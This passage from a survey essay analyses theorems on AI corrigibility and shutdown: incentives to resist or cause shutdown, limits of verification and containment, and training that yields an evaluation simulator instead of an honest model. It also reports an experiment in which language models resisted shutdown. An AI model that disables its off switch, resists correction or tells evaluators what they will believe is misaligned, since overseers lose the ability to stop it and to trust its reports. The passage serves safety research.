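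They would not fix a second problem, that the test cannot distinguish a zero probability of violation from a small one. Consider an agent that flips 20 coins and disables its off switch if they all land heads. It does so about once in a million runs, so it will almost certainly pass. By the two-point method, telling it apart from a safe agent takes on the order of a million runs. With 200 coins, no feasible number of runs would be enough.

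Even a randomised test probably can't determine quickly whether an agent has zero probability of resisting correction. Any Boolean formula can be turned into an agent that picks random truth values for the variables, then disables its off switch if those values make the formula true. The probability that this agent disables the switch is zero exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula. A fast randomised test for zero probability would therefore determine whether any given formula is satisfiable, which would give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP. Most complexity theorists believe that this is impossible.

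Nayebi's result therefore requires that every agent under test either never violates corrigibility within H steps or does so with a probability of at least q. Under that condition, running an agent about 3/q times without adding noise, and failing it if it commits any violation, catches an unsafe agent about 95% of the time. But real agents may not meet this condition, and an attacker could choose a violation probability between 0 and q.

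Nayebi adds that the check can be a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier of a claim without revealing anything else, so developers would not have to disclose a model's weights. But in his proof the developer sends no messages and the verifier reruns the test alone, which requires the agent's code. To keep the weights secret, someone other than the verifier would have to run the simulations and pass on only the noisy results.

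An agent that waits until step H + 1 to misbehave will pass any check of H steps. Nayebi recommends repeating the check regularly, which would cover the later steps if each check began from the agent's current state. Checking a longer horizon can take a lot of computation, though. Panigrahy and Sharan show that for any time limit T and any accurate, deterministic verifier, some program provably does not halt within T steps, yet the verifier needs nearly T steps to confirm it. In the worst case, then, such a verifier can do little better than run the program, even though humans can prove the same fact with a proof whose length does not depend on T.

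### Would a superintelligence run any program?

Nayebi's reduction closely resembles an earlier one in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, by Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021). They proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program R and input D, whether R will harm humans when run on D. Their proof uses a program that runs an arbitrary Turing machine and then executes a routine that harms humans.

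To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program, that its input can contain any program, and that its language includes an operation that harms humans. The arbitrary program can then be part of the input, so the problem could be undecidable even for a single fixed machine.

The proof needs a machine that can simulate any program and that carries out the harmful operation when a simulation ends. A spreadsheet with unlimited memory could meet the first condition, but if it has no command for sending email, no simulation will make it send one. We would already know that a machine meeting both conditions is dangerous on some inputs, but no algorithm can correctly decide, for every input, whether it is one of them.

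The claim in the paper's title also depends on a demanding definition of containment. The control strategy must block the machine whenever it would do harm and allow it to act otherwise. An operator who always blocks the machine prevents all harm but does not count as having contained it. The theorem therefore rules out a perfect filter but still allows a cautious one that sometimes blocks harmless actions. Alfonseca and colleagues note that approximate methods can help with undecidable problems, and conclude that the best case is an arbitrarily small but positive error rate.

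After the paper attracted press coverage, researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). They accept the theorem but point out that engineers choose which programs to build, and some programs are easy to predict, such as one that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. They also challenge the assumption that a superintelligence would run arbitrary subroutines, since developers could design an AI system that does not.

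Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They argued that methods for verifying restricted classes of programs would not help, because a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change must be written in a Turing-complete language (one that can express any algorithm) and take the state of the world as its input. But a program can be verifiable even if its language can also express unverifiable ones. CSER cites the formal verification of an operating system as a counterexample.

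The reply is right about the theorem but less reassuring about current practice, because developers do not write a neural network's behaviour line by line, and AI agents now routinely write and run their own programs. An operator can get some guarantees without banning these programs by limiting their running time and access. CSER also grants that a system predictable in principle may be too complex to predict in practice.

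### Building agents that can be checked

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) have tried to turn this objection into a design method in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They assume a judge function that determines whether an output is acceptable for a given input. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every model whether all its outputs are acceptable. But developers can start from a finite set of components proved acceptable and combine them only in ways that preserve this property. They can then list infinitely many acceptable models, although no procedure can list every acceptable model.

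Melo and colleagues' simplest design is a filter. The judge function checks the model's output, and if the output is unacceptable, the system returns a fallback that the function is known to approve. This works for any model that always halts, however it was trained. They concede that the main difficulty is defining the judge function. For corrigibility, the function would have to recognise every way of interfering with shutdown, including a series of actions that each look harmless.

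Agents complicate this, because they call a model repeatedly in a loop that may never end. Melo and colleagues therefore want every system to be guaranteed to halt, for instance by a global step counter, and claim that this also makes its other properties decidable. Halting on every input does not ensure this. Suppose a program takes a number n, runs another program P for n steps, and misbehaves if P has halted by then. It halts on every input, but deciding whether it ever misbehaves would solve the halting problem for P. A fixed limit on the total number of steps does make such properties decidable, because the system can then read only a limited amount of input, which leaves finitely many cases, though there may still be far too many to check.

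An agent that can rewrite itself might also remove its filter or step counter. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes that an algorithm can check such a system at one instant, but that no algorithm can extend that check to cover changes the system later makes to itself. On this view, only narrow systems, whose behaviour has stopped evolving, can be permanently certified. This conclusion depends on how much the agent can rewrite. If the filter runs on separate hardware that the agent cannot alter, a proof about the filter's outputs remains valid however the agent changes its own code.

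These proofs show that no universal test for corrigibility exists, so more computing power or better engineering will not produce one. They leave open whether a particular design can be proved to accept correction. For such a proof, developers would need a formal definition of resisting correction that covers the ways an agent could actually resist, and an agent simple enough to reason about but still useful.

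## Whether an agent with consistent preferences can accept shutdown

No test can identify every agent that will resist correction, but developers might still design an agent whose preferences give it no reason to resist. Several researchers have used theorems from decision theory about what consistent preferences imply to argue that such an agent is hard to build. Most of these arguments are instantiations, because they treat the AI system as the kind of decision-maker the theorems already cover. In all of these arguments, an agent "prefers" one outcome to another if it acts as though it does.

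### Thornley's shutdown theorems

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, considers an agent with a shutdown button and three options. If the agent leaves the button alone, it expects someone to press it with probability g. It can try to prevent this, which lowers the probability to f, or try to cause it, which raises the probability to h. Nothing else about the future depends on the choice. Thornley's first theorem makes six assumptions about how the agent ranks lotteries, which assign probabilities to trajectories (complete sequences of states and actions):

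1. Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else is available.
2. Backward Induction: the agent predicts what it would do at the next step and uses the prediction to evaluate its present options.
3. Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in whether it tried to prevent the pressing, tried to cause it or left the button alone.
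4. Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: moving probability between two prospects that the agent ranks equally makes no difference to it.
5. Transitivity: if the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, it ranks X at least as high as Z.
6. Better Chances: the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower one.

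According to the theorem, an agent will reliably choose Prevent if it prefers the outcome with the button unpressed, and Cause if it prefers the outcome with the button pressed.

Suppose the agent's job is to discover facts. It expects to discover ten in total if it keeps running and four if it shuts down. Let f be 0.1, g be 0.5 and h be 0.9. The expected totals are:

- Prevent: 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.4
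- Leave: 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7
- Cause: 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6

The agent therefore tries to keep the shutdown button from being pressed. If its developers make shutdown worth twelve facts instead of four, the totals become 10.2, 11 and 11.8, and the agent tries to get itself shut down. Shutdown must be worth exactly ten facts for the agent to have no reason to interfere.

An agent would also leave the button alone if it had no preference about whether it was pressed. Thornley's second theorem shows that this is rare among useful agents with complete preferences. An agent's preferences are complete if, for any two lotteries, it either prefers one or is indifferent, in which case the slightest improvement to either breaks the tie. Thornley imagines short and long runs in which the agent discovers between zero and five facts, and prefers more facts when runs are the same length. If it is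 indifferent between a short run with five facts and a long run with three, it must prefer a long run with four to that short run. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs of a short and a long run.

Thornley's third theorem shows that an agent with even a little patience will sometimes interfere with the shutdown button, even though doing so usually takes time or resources. Suppose the agent would rather achieve 6, 2 and 5 units of its goal in three successive steps than achieve 6 and 2 and then shut down. Suppose also that it is patient enough to prefer 5, 2 and 8 to 6, 2 and 5. By transitivity, it prefers 5, 2 and 8 to 6, 2 and shutdown, so it would give up a unit in the first step as part of a plan that avoids shutdown in the third.

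Thornley offers the theorems as a checklist. For each condition, developers can ask whether a useful agent could violate it and whether violating it would help keep the agent shutdownable. On a first look, he found no condition for which both answers were clearly yes.

### What a request to shut down changes

Thornley doubts that developers could be confident of dropping the third assumption, although it looks like the easiest to drop. They could train an agent to dislike tampering with its button, but they cannot reliably predict or explain what AI systems do, and "button manipulation" seems to be a complex concept, so the trained aversion might be too narrow or too weak. In the example above, an aversion worth three facts is enough to make the agent choose Leave, because it lowers the value of Prevent from 9.4 to 6.4, below the 7 for Leave. The same aversion would be too weak if the agent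 could discover a hundred facts by staying on, since Prevent would be worth 87.4 even after the penalty, and Leave only 52.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objects that nobody has asked Thornley's agent to shut down. A dog that prefers to eat something disgusting off the pavement may still drop it when its owner tells it to. Thorstad adds an earlier step to the model, in which a person may ask the agent to shut down, and argues that the request matters in two ways.

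First, the request is evidence that continuing may be dangerous. Suppose that after the request, our agent thinks there is a 20% chance that continuing will cause a disaster as bad as losing a hundred facts. Continuing is now worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, less than the 4 for shutting down. All six assumptions can still hold, and by Thornley's theorem the agent will now try to get the shutdown button pressed. Thornley would count that as a failure, but Thorstad sees nothing wrong with an agent that encourages its own shutdown when its actions would be catastrophic.

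Second, the request becomes part of the trajectory. An agent that cares about respecting people's wishes will distinguish a history in which it complied with a request to stop from one in which it blocked the button after the same request. Such an agent violates the third assumption without special training about buttons. Thorstad argues that training a specific aversion is necessary only if agents are otherwise inclined to ignore urgent requests and cause catastrophes, and that Thornley's theorems do not show that they are.

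The objection defeats the theorem as a proof of danger, but it does not show that real agents will respect requests. Some evidence comes from an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad discusses. They gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user's prompt told them to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by also explaining how to comply. An explicit request changed these models' behaviour, though little was at stake in the task.

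### Rewards for where the agent ends up

*Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent*, which Alexander Turner published in 2021 under the name TurnTrout, relies on a closely related assumption for its result. "VNM" stands for John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms exactly when the agent can be represented as maximising the expected value of some utility function. The axioms are completeness, transitivity, independence (mixing two lotteries with the same third one does not change their order) and continuity (no outcome is infinitely better or worse than another).

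In Turner's model, an agent moves among three states, A, B and C, for ten steps, and its reward depends only on where it ends up. At the first step it can disable correction and then go to any state. Otherwise, its developers install a new policy that takes it to a state of their choice. Turner calls the agent strictly corrigible if disabling correction is never optimal, and weakly corrigible if allowing correction is at least tied for best.

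Suppose the developers want to send the agent to C. Strict corrigibility requires the reward for C to exceed the reward for every state the agent could reach by disabling correction. This is impossible because C is one of those states, and its reward can't exceed itself. Weak corrigibility only requires the reward for C to be at least as high as the others. But if the developers might choose any of the three states, all three must have the same reward, and then the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another.

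The developers could instead reward the agent more for ending up in a state after correction than for ending up in the same state without it. The agent would then allow correction, but it would also manipulate the developers into correcting it if it could and they had not planned to. Its ranking of end states is the same whether or not they plan to correct it, so the ranking cannot both make the agent accept correction when people choose to give it and leave that choice to them.

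Koen Holtman, an AI safety researcher, replied that the proof works only because the utility function scores the end state. A utility function that scores the whole history, including the agent's actions, can directly penalise the agent for disabling correction. Turner had dismissed such a penalty as a "hacky prohibition". Holtman answered that the post had in effect proved that corrigibility may need hacky prohibitions.

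Holtman is right about the mathematics. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not restrict what can count as an outcome. For any fixed rule of behaviour, we can give utility 1 to every history in which the agent follows the rule and 0 to every other. Under this utility function, an agent that always accepts correction maximises expected utility, so its preferences satisfy all four axioms. Consistency alone is therefore compatible with accepting shutdown, although this construction does not provide a way to train such an agent or to define manipulation so that the rule excludes it. Turner's result and Thornley's first theorem both assume, in addition to consistency, that the agent does not care how it reaches an outcome.

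A commenter suggested a stronger title, "Corrigibility Is Never VNM-Coherent In MDPs" (MDPs, or Markov decision processes, are a standard model of sequential choice). TurnTrout declined because he had proved the result only for this environment. He later narrowed the title to refer to "a certain formalization" of corrigibility. In 2023 he added that the post was "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He argued that reward functions are not goals, that reward in training mainly serves to update the network, and that real policies are not optimal.

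Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried in 2023 to connect this kind of result to training. In their theorem, as Thorstad describes it, an agent in a new situation can shut down or move to states it never visited in training. If a reward function makes shutdown optimal, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to makes shutdown no longer optimal, provided the agent cares enough about the future. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the training data. Shutdown-averse reward functions are then at least as likely as shutdown-favouring ones, and adding more states that the agent can keep returning to makes shutdown arbitrarily unlikely.

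Thorstad rejects the equal-probability assumption because trained systems generalise. A model that has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably not steal an albino one, even if it has never encountered an albino snake. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly argues, against earlier work by Turner and colleagues, that what would happen under most rearrangements of an agent's values is weak evidence of what the agent will do. The equal-probability assumption is certainly too strong for current language models, which often follow instructions in unfamiliar situations. However, rejecting it does not establish how these models generalise to shutdown when the stakes are high.

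### Nayebi's five-part utility

Nayebi proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five of Soares and colleagues' criteria for corrigibility in every environment of a certain kind. The environment has three special features:

- an action OFF, after which all rewards are zero
- an action REWIRE, which permanently replaces all rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward
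- catastrophic states to which the reward function mistakenly gives positive rewards.

An agent that maximises its total discounted reward will avoid OFF whenever it can gain more than zero by continuing. It will choose REWIRE whenever it can, and it will pass through a catastrophic state to reach a large enough reward beyond it.

REWIRE is a strong assumption. In Nayebi's proof, the inflated reward starts in the same step as the rewiring, so no penalty for the action can deter the agent. The agent must also value whatever reward its signal will give after the tampering. An agent that evaluated the future by its present reward function would gain nothing from inflating the signal.

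Nayebi's proposed remedy has five parts. In the simplest version, the agent makes one choice: it acts at once (which disables the off switch), waits for a person's approval or turns itself off. Its utility has these components:

1. Deference: +1 for waiting and −1 for acting or turning off.
2. Switch access: a penalty for changing the expected probability that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything the agent tells the person is true, and −1 otherwise.
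4. Caution: a penalty for changing how well the agent expects to be able to achieve a range of other goals, compared with doing nothing.
5. Task performance: a score between −B and B.

Nayebi multiplies each part by a weight and adds the results. The weights α₁ to α₅ decrease, with gaps large enough that no gain in a lower part can compensate for a failure in deference, truthfulness or caution. For example, if B is 1 and the smallest possible nonzero caution penalty is one half, weights of 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1 meet his conditions. Waiting is worth at least 10 − 6 − 5 − 1 = −2, even if the agent lies, has the greatest possible side effects and fails at its task. Acting or turning off is worth at most −10 + 6 + 1 = −3. The agent therefore always waits, and the rules of the game guarantee that the person's decision takes effect.

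Nayebi calls this weighted sum lexicographic. In a true lexicographic ordering, no amount of a lower-ranked good can outweigh any amount of a higher-ranked one. But a weighted sum is a single number, like the RLHF score he objects to, so his agent also maximises a scalar.

The example avoids the no-go result because the game contains no REWIRE action. The highest utility the agent can get is 10 + 6 + 1 = 17, so if we added an action that replaced the total with 35, the agent would choose it over waiting, however carefully we had separated the five utility functions. The version with several rounds also has no action that can change these functions. Separating them may make the reward easier to design and inspect, but it does not remove the incentive to tamper.

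The theorem for several rounds also applies only if the agent discounts future rewards heavily. Let γ be the discount factor, so a reward one round later counts γ times as much as the same reward now. Nayebi requires each of three safety margins to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights (with α₅ multiplied by B). The margin for caution is less than α₄, while the sum is more than 4α₄ because the first three weights are all larger than α₄. So γ/(1 − γ) must be below 1/8, and γ below 1/9. A reward two rounds away then counts less than 1/81 as much as the same reward now. Nayebi notes that raising α₁ cannot meet the condition once γ reaches 1/2, and suggests clipping the rewards, but the theorem as stated requires γ below 1/9.

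Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, propose a true lexicographic ordering. They first rederive Thornley's result by assuming that preferences about shutdown are independent of preferences about the task. Under that assumption, shutting down has the same value whatever the person has asked for. They therefore let that value depend on the instruction, much as Thorstad does, and give obeying the instruction infinitely more weight than the task.

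This approach drops the continuity axiom. One drawback is that an agent will never start its task if it can always make obedience slightly more certain, for instance by checking the button once more.

### Uncertainty as a reason to defer

Decision theory also has a theorem that favours accepting shutdown. An agent that maximises expected utility and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule never expects to lose by receiving free information, because it can ignore the information. "The Off-Switch Game" (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) applies this idea to shutdown. A robot wants to maximise a person's utility but is unsure what the person values. It can act, switch itself off, or defer to the person. If it defers, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off, and that decision gives the robot information about what the person values.

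Suppose the robot thinks its action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Deferring to someone who always decides correctly is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the person blocks the action whenever it would do harm. If the person decides wrongly with probability e, deferring is worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting if e is below 40%. But a robot that is certain the action is worth 10 does worse by deferring to anyone who might make a mistake.

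*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what happens when the robot has the wrong model of what it is uncertain about. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game. In the paper's example, the robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a gamble worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. In one case in ten, a programming error has flipped a sign, so the robot calculates the value of the gamble as 2 + 52θ.

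After choosing the gamble, the robot can still shut down for a reward of 0. But the faulty robot values continuing at either 2 or 54, so it continues whatever it is told about θ. In the 5% of games where the robot is faulty and θ is 1, the person loses 50, which lowers their average result by 2.5 per game. The person can never gain more than 2 in a game, so no strategy gives them a positive expected result.

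A robot with a hard-coded response to the shutdown command does better. The person recommends the safe action and orders a shutdown if the robot ignores the advice, which yields 0.9 on average. However, a faulty robot may avoid the place where the command works if it can. Carey also tries a form of "utility indifference", in which shutting down is worth as much to the robot as continuing would have been. The robot still goes around the button if it gains even a trivial amount by doing so.

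The theorem behind the off-switch game requires the robot to have correct beliefs about the unknown part of the person's utility, given the evidence. Carey's robot does not, because its model contains an error. This is a serious objection, since people want an off switch mainly for cases where the designers have made a mistake. Sven Neth's 2025 article *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* adds that a robot might not defer because it might not value learning or, even if it does, because it might not be certain to learn what people prefer.

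Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, prove that an agent's expected value to a person cannot be negative if three conditions hold, none of which requires the agent to maximise anything. The agent must shut down when the person asks (obedience), it must ensure that the person asks whenever continuing would be worse than stopping (vigilance), and shutting it down must never do harm on average (caution). Obedience and vigilance together ensure that the agent shuts down whenever continuing would be worse, so the person does at least as well as if it always shut down. By caution, always shutting down has an expected value of at least zero. Caution also excludes an agent that makes itself indispensable. Vigilance is the hard condition to meet, because the person must recognise when continuing is harmful.

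### Agents that do not care how long they run

Thornley's second theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, and he proposes giving up that assumption. An agent with incomplete preferences can have a preferential gap, where it prefers neither of two options and still prefers neither after one is slightly improved. For example, a person might have no preference between receiving a Fabergé egg and recovering a lost wedding album, and still have none if a dollar is added to the egg.

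AI safety researchers have often cited "coherence theorems" as showing that an agent must maximise expected utility or risk ending up with less than it could have had. Thornley argues that no such theorem exists. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, assumes completeness and is not about losses.

The usual argument for completeness is a "money pump". Suppose an agent prefers a long run with five facts to a long run with four, but has a preferential gap between either of these and a certain short run. It might trade the long run with five facts for the short run, then trade that for the long run with four, and end up worse off by its own standards. Thornley answers that the agent can follow a policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down, which rules out the second trade. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the trades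 on offer, this policy never makes it act against a preference.

One commenter objected that every theorem has assumptions, and that informal descriptions often omit some. If an agent's preferences are assumed to be complete and transitive, a theorem connects avoiding such losses to maximising expected utility. The commenter also said that others had already questioned whether AI systems must have such preferences. Thornley accepted that the theorem holds under those assumptions, and the remaining disagreement was mostly about whether earlier authors had made a mistake. Neither side claimed that an agent must have complete preferences to avoid such losses.

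This leaves room for Thornley's proposal to train agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. Such an agent prefers five facts to four when both runs are long or both are short, but never prefers a long run to a short one or the reverse. It therefore has no preference about whether someone presses the button, so the first theorem gives no reason to expect it to interfere.

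Thorstad describes an experiment in which Cullen and colleagues (2026), including Thornley, trained agents to collect coins in small grid worlds where pressing a button postpones shutdown. They measured each agent's neutrality, which is highest when the agent is equally likely to bring about each available run length, and its usefulness, which compares the coins it collects with the most it could have collected in a run of that length. The trained agents scored close to the maximum on both.

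Thorstad objects that this measure of usefulness does not count what a neutral agent gives up. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run, or two in a long run if it presses the button. A neutral agent does each half the time and averages 1.5 coins, while an ordinary agent always collects two. If the long run offers a thousand coins, the neutral agent averages about 500 but still gets a perfect usefulness score.

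Some of this loss is intended, because an agent that always chooses the longer run always postpones its shutdown. But an agent should sometimes extend its run, for example by recharging its battery, and run length alone does not distinguish recharging from resisting its operators. A perfectly neutral agent in this game also still presses the button to postpone its shutdown half the time.

*Corrigibility Transformation*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, aims to avoid this drawback. It converts nearly any goal into one that leads the agent to accept shutdown and other updates. Developers obtain a prediction of how much reward each action would lead to if the agent could reject all updates without penalty. The agent then picks the action with the highest predicted reward, without considering how its choice affects later predictions.

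Suppose that, if no update occurred, an agent would discover ten facts by starting work immediately, but only nine if it first spent time disabling its off switch. The ordinary agent may still disable the switch, because it expects that an update would otherwise stop it early. The transformed agent's score is calculated as if no update will occur, so it gains nothing by preventing one and starts work immediately to discover the extra fact.

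The paper proves that the transformed goals perform as well as any corrigible goal can, and that they give the agent reasons to allow interruptions in the middle of an action and to avoid deliberately modifying itself. The method produced corrigible behaviour in grid worlds and in language models prompted with the goal. Thornley's first theorem does not apply to the method because the agent no longer ranks its options by what it expects to happen. The method depends instead on accurate predictions about a situation that will often not occur, in which the agent is free to reject every update.

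## Training a model to report what it knows

An agent that obeys a request to shut down protects people only if someone knows when to make the request. A capable AI system may notice a danger before its operators do, so they would want it to answer honestly when asked. Developers could try to train for this by rewarding correct answers. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that a broad class of such training cannot be relied on to produce an honest model, even if all the feedback is correct.

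### How the theorem models training

Friedl and colleagues describe the training environment with a causal influence diagram, a network of variables joined by arrows. Chance variables describe the world, decision variables are the agent's choices, and utility variables are its rewards. An arrow into a decision variable shows information the agent has when it decides, and other arrows show direct influence.

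In the main example, an AI system reads reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, then answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects these measurements, so the system may be able to infer it. But sunshine is latent for the developers, who have no record of it, so the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward.

A training strategy consists of a reward function that depends only on what the developers can observe, a procedure for collecting data under the conditions available to them, and an algorithm that uses the data to turn an initial agent into a trained one. An agent is robustly capable if it earns the highest possible expected reward under every condition in question.

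An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it gives the value that the agent considers most probable. A football referee who relies on a linesman with 99% accuracy will make an honest but wrong call about once in a hundred. This definition ignores confidence. An agent that is 60% sure the diamond is still in the vault honestly answers "yes", just as it would at 99.9%, though the owners would want to know about the 40% chance that it is gone.

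Honesty and truthfulness provably coincide for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations give the right answer a probability of 1. Rewarding true answers can also encourage honesty when the agent is uncertain, because its best guess has the highest chance of earning the reward. Friedl and colleagues also cite a theorem that no scoring rule can elicit the value someone considers most probable, but that theorem concerns continuous quantities. If a question has finitely many possible answers, giving one point for the right answer is enough to elicit the one they consider most probable.

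### When the evaluator decides what counts as true

Developers who cannot observe the truth must rely on an evaluator, which may be a person or an automated system. The agent earns 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's best guess, and 0 otherwise. An evaluation simulator is an agent that always gives the answer the evaluator would believe. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, the original report on the problem from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), considers a human evaluator and calls such an agent a human simulator.

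The impossibility proof starts with a lemma about ambiguous goals. Suppose that two goals make exactly the same policies optimal in training, but that pursuing the wrong one has very bad results under some other condition. Suppose also that the training strategy may output any agent that is optimal in training. Then it may output an agent that pursues the wrong goal everywhere, because that agent is also optimal in training.

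To apply this to honesty, suppose the evaluator is always right in training but wrong under some later condition. The goals "give the most probable answer" and "give the evaluator's answer" then agree in training but differ under that condition. By the lemma, a strategy that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may output an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

A separate theorem applies when the evaluator makes learnable mistakes in training. A mistake is learnable if the agent can predict from its observations that the evaluator will believe something other than what is most probably true. The agent then gets more reward for repeating the mistake than for correcting it, so every robustly capable agent is dishonest. Random errors do not have this effect. If an evaluator reverses 10% of labels at random, the true label is still the best prediction of the evaluator's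 label.

The proof of this theorem has a gap. It must rule out agents that share the evaluator's false belief, because they would repeat the mistake honestly. Friedl and colleagues do this using their result that a capable agent's best guesses are correct. That result requires observations that settle the question and near-optimal performance under a wide range of conditions, but the theorem as stated assumes neither. It is safer to read the theorem as applying only to agents that know better than their evaluator.

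### An example with code review

Friedl and colleagues also discuss a system that labels code as correct or faulty, with an engineer as the evaluator. Suppose the engineer catches every ordinary bug but no subtle ones, and the system can recognise both. The training data contain no subtle bugs, so the engineer's labels are all correct.

| Type of snippet | Number in training | Number in later use | Honest label | Simulator's label |
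|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 7,000 | 70,000 | correct | correct |
| Ordinary bug | 3,000 | 25,000 | faulty | faulty |
| Subtle bug | 0 | 5,000 | faulty | correct |

Both policies earn all 10,000 points in training, but they disagree on 5% of the snippets in later use. The simulator approves 75,000 of the snippets in later use, and one in 15 of those it approves has a subtle bug. Spot checks by the same engineer would make the problem worse, because the simulator would appear right every time and the honest system would appear wrong 5% of the time.

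More training snippets of the same kinds would not change the odds between the two policies, because both fit the snippets equally well. Developers who initially thought honesty four times as likely as simulation should still think so after ten million snippets.

With correct labels, a small sample from later use would probably be enough. Since 5% of snippets contain subtle bugs, the chance that 100 random snippets include at least one is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%. But the engineer cannot supply correct labels. If the developers add subtle bugs to the training data at the same 5% rate and use the engineer's labels, the simulator still scores 100% and the honest policy scores only 95%. Training then favours the simulator because the model can learn the engineer's mistakes from the data.

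The developers could instead plant subtle bugs themselves and label them correctly. This would rule out a policy that simulates the engineer, but not one that recognises only the kinds of bugs the developers know how to plant.

### Underdetermination and what removes it

This proof is an instance of underdetermination, the general fact that several hypotheses can fit the same data. It does not map a separate hard problem onto the training problem, as the cryptographic arguments about ELK do. In Brcic and Yampolskiy's terms, the mechanism is indistinguishability. More computing power would not help tell the two agents apart, but a single observation on which they differ might.

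The theorem's conclusion is also close to its premise. The premise is that a strategy may output any agent that is optimal in training, so the proof only has to show that an evaluation simulator is one of those agents. Friedl and colleagues' definitions are therefore at least as useful as the theorem, because they identify what a successful method would have to change.

Two older results show how such a problem can persist or disappear when researchers add assumptions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies how to infer what a person wants from what they do. It represents a person by a reward function and a planner, which turns reward functions into policies and so contains all the person's biases and errors. Even an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation cannot tell which reward function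 and planner produced that behaviour. Any reward function fits, because the planner might ignore it and always return the observed policy.

For example, a man who loses every game of chess may want to win but play badly, or he may want to lose and be good at losing. Every move he makes fits both explanations.

The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something. From any explanation of the person's behaviour, a short program can calculate the policy and then construct one of three absurd explanations:

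- The person values nothing, and the planner always returns the observed policy.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever they in fact do and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person has the negative of that reward function, and the planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these explanations is therefore almost as simple as the simplest possible one. Similarly, negating the reward function and making the planner pursue the opposite of the reward it is given leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds little complexity, so the explanation that the man wants to lose is about as simple as the explanation that he wants to win.

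This proof assumes a programming language in which such operations are short, as they are in ordinary languages. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones. A sensible explanation would have to specify, for instance, why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They propose adding "normative assumptions" about what people probably want and what counts as roughly rational. People must already share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about one another's preferences.

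Armstrong and Mindermann's observer has already seen all of the person's possible behaviour, so watching for longer cannot help, whereas an honest model and an evaluation simulator eventually behave differently. Friedl and colleagues do not examine whether a preference for simpler models would favour the honest one. The sign-reversal argument does not apply here, because a simulator is not an honest model with two signs reversed. An honest model only has to report what it already represents, while a simulator also needs a model of the evaluator, which a language model trained on human writing may already have.

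Researchers in independent component analysis (ICA) have found several kinds of information that do remove the ambiguity. ICA tries to recover hidden signals from mixtures of them, such as individual voices from the recordings of several microphones. The data are x = f(s), where the sources s are statistically independent and f is an unknown invertible function. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) explains that this problem has a unique solution, up to trivial changes, when f is linear and at most one source is Gaussian, but not when f is nonlinear.

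To see why, take two sources and transform each separately so that it has a standard normal distribution. Call the results z₁ and z₂. Now define

t₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and t₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2.

These are also independent standard normal variables, so with a different mixing function they could have produced exactly the same data. But each one combines both of the true sources.

Knowing the time of each observation can resolve this. Suppose z₁ has a variance of 0.5 in the morning and 1.5 in the afternoon, while z₂ always has a variance of 1. If z₁ and z₂ have means of zero and are independent within each half of the day, the covariance of t₁ and t₂ is half the difference between the variances, which is −0.25 in the morning and 0.25 in the afternoon. These average to zero over the whole day, but an analyst who knows the time can see that t₁ and t₂ are not independent and reject them.

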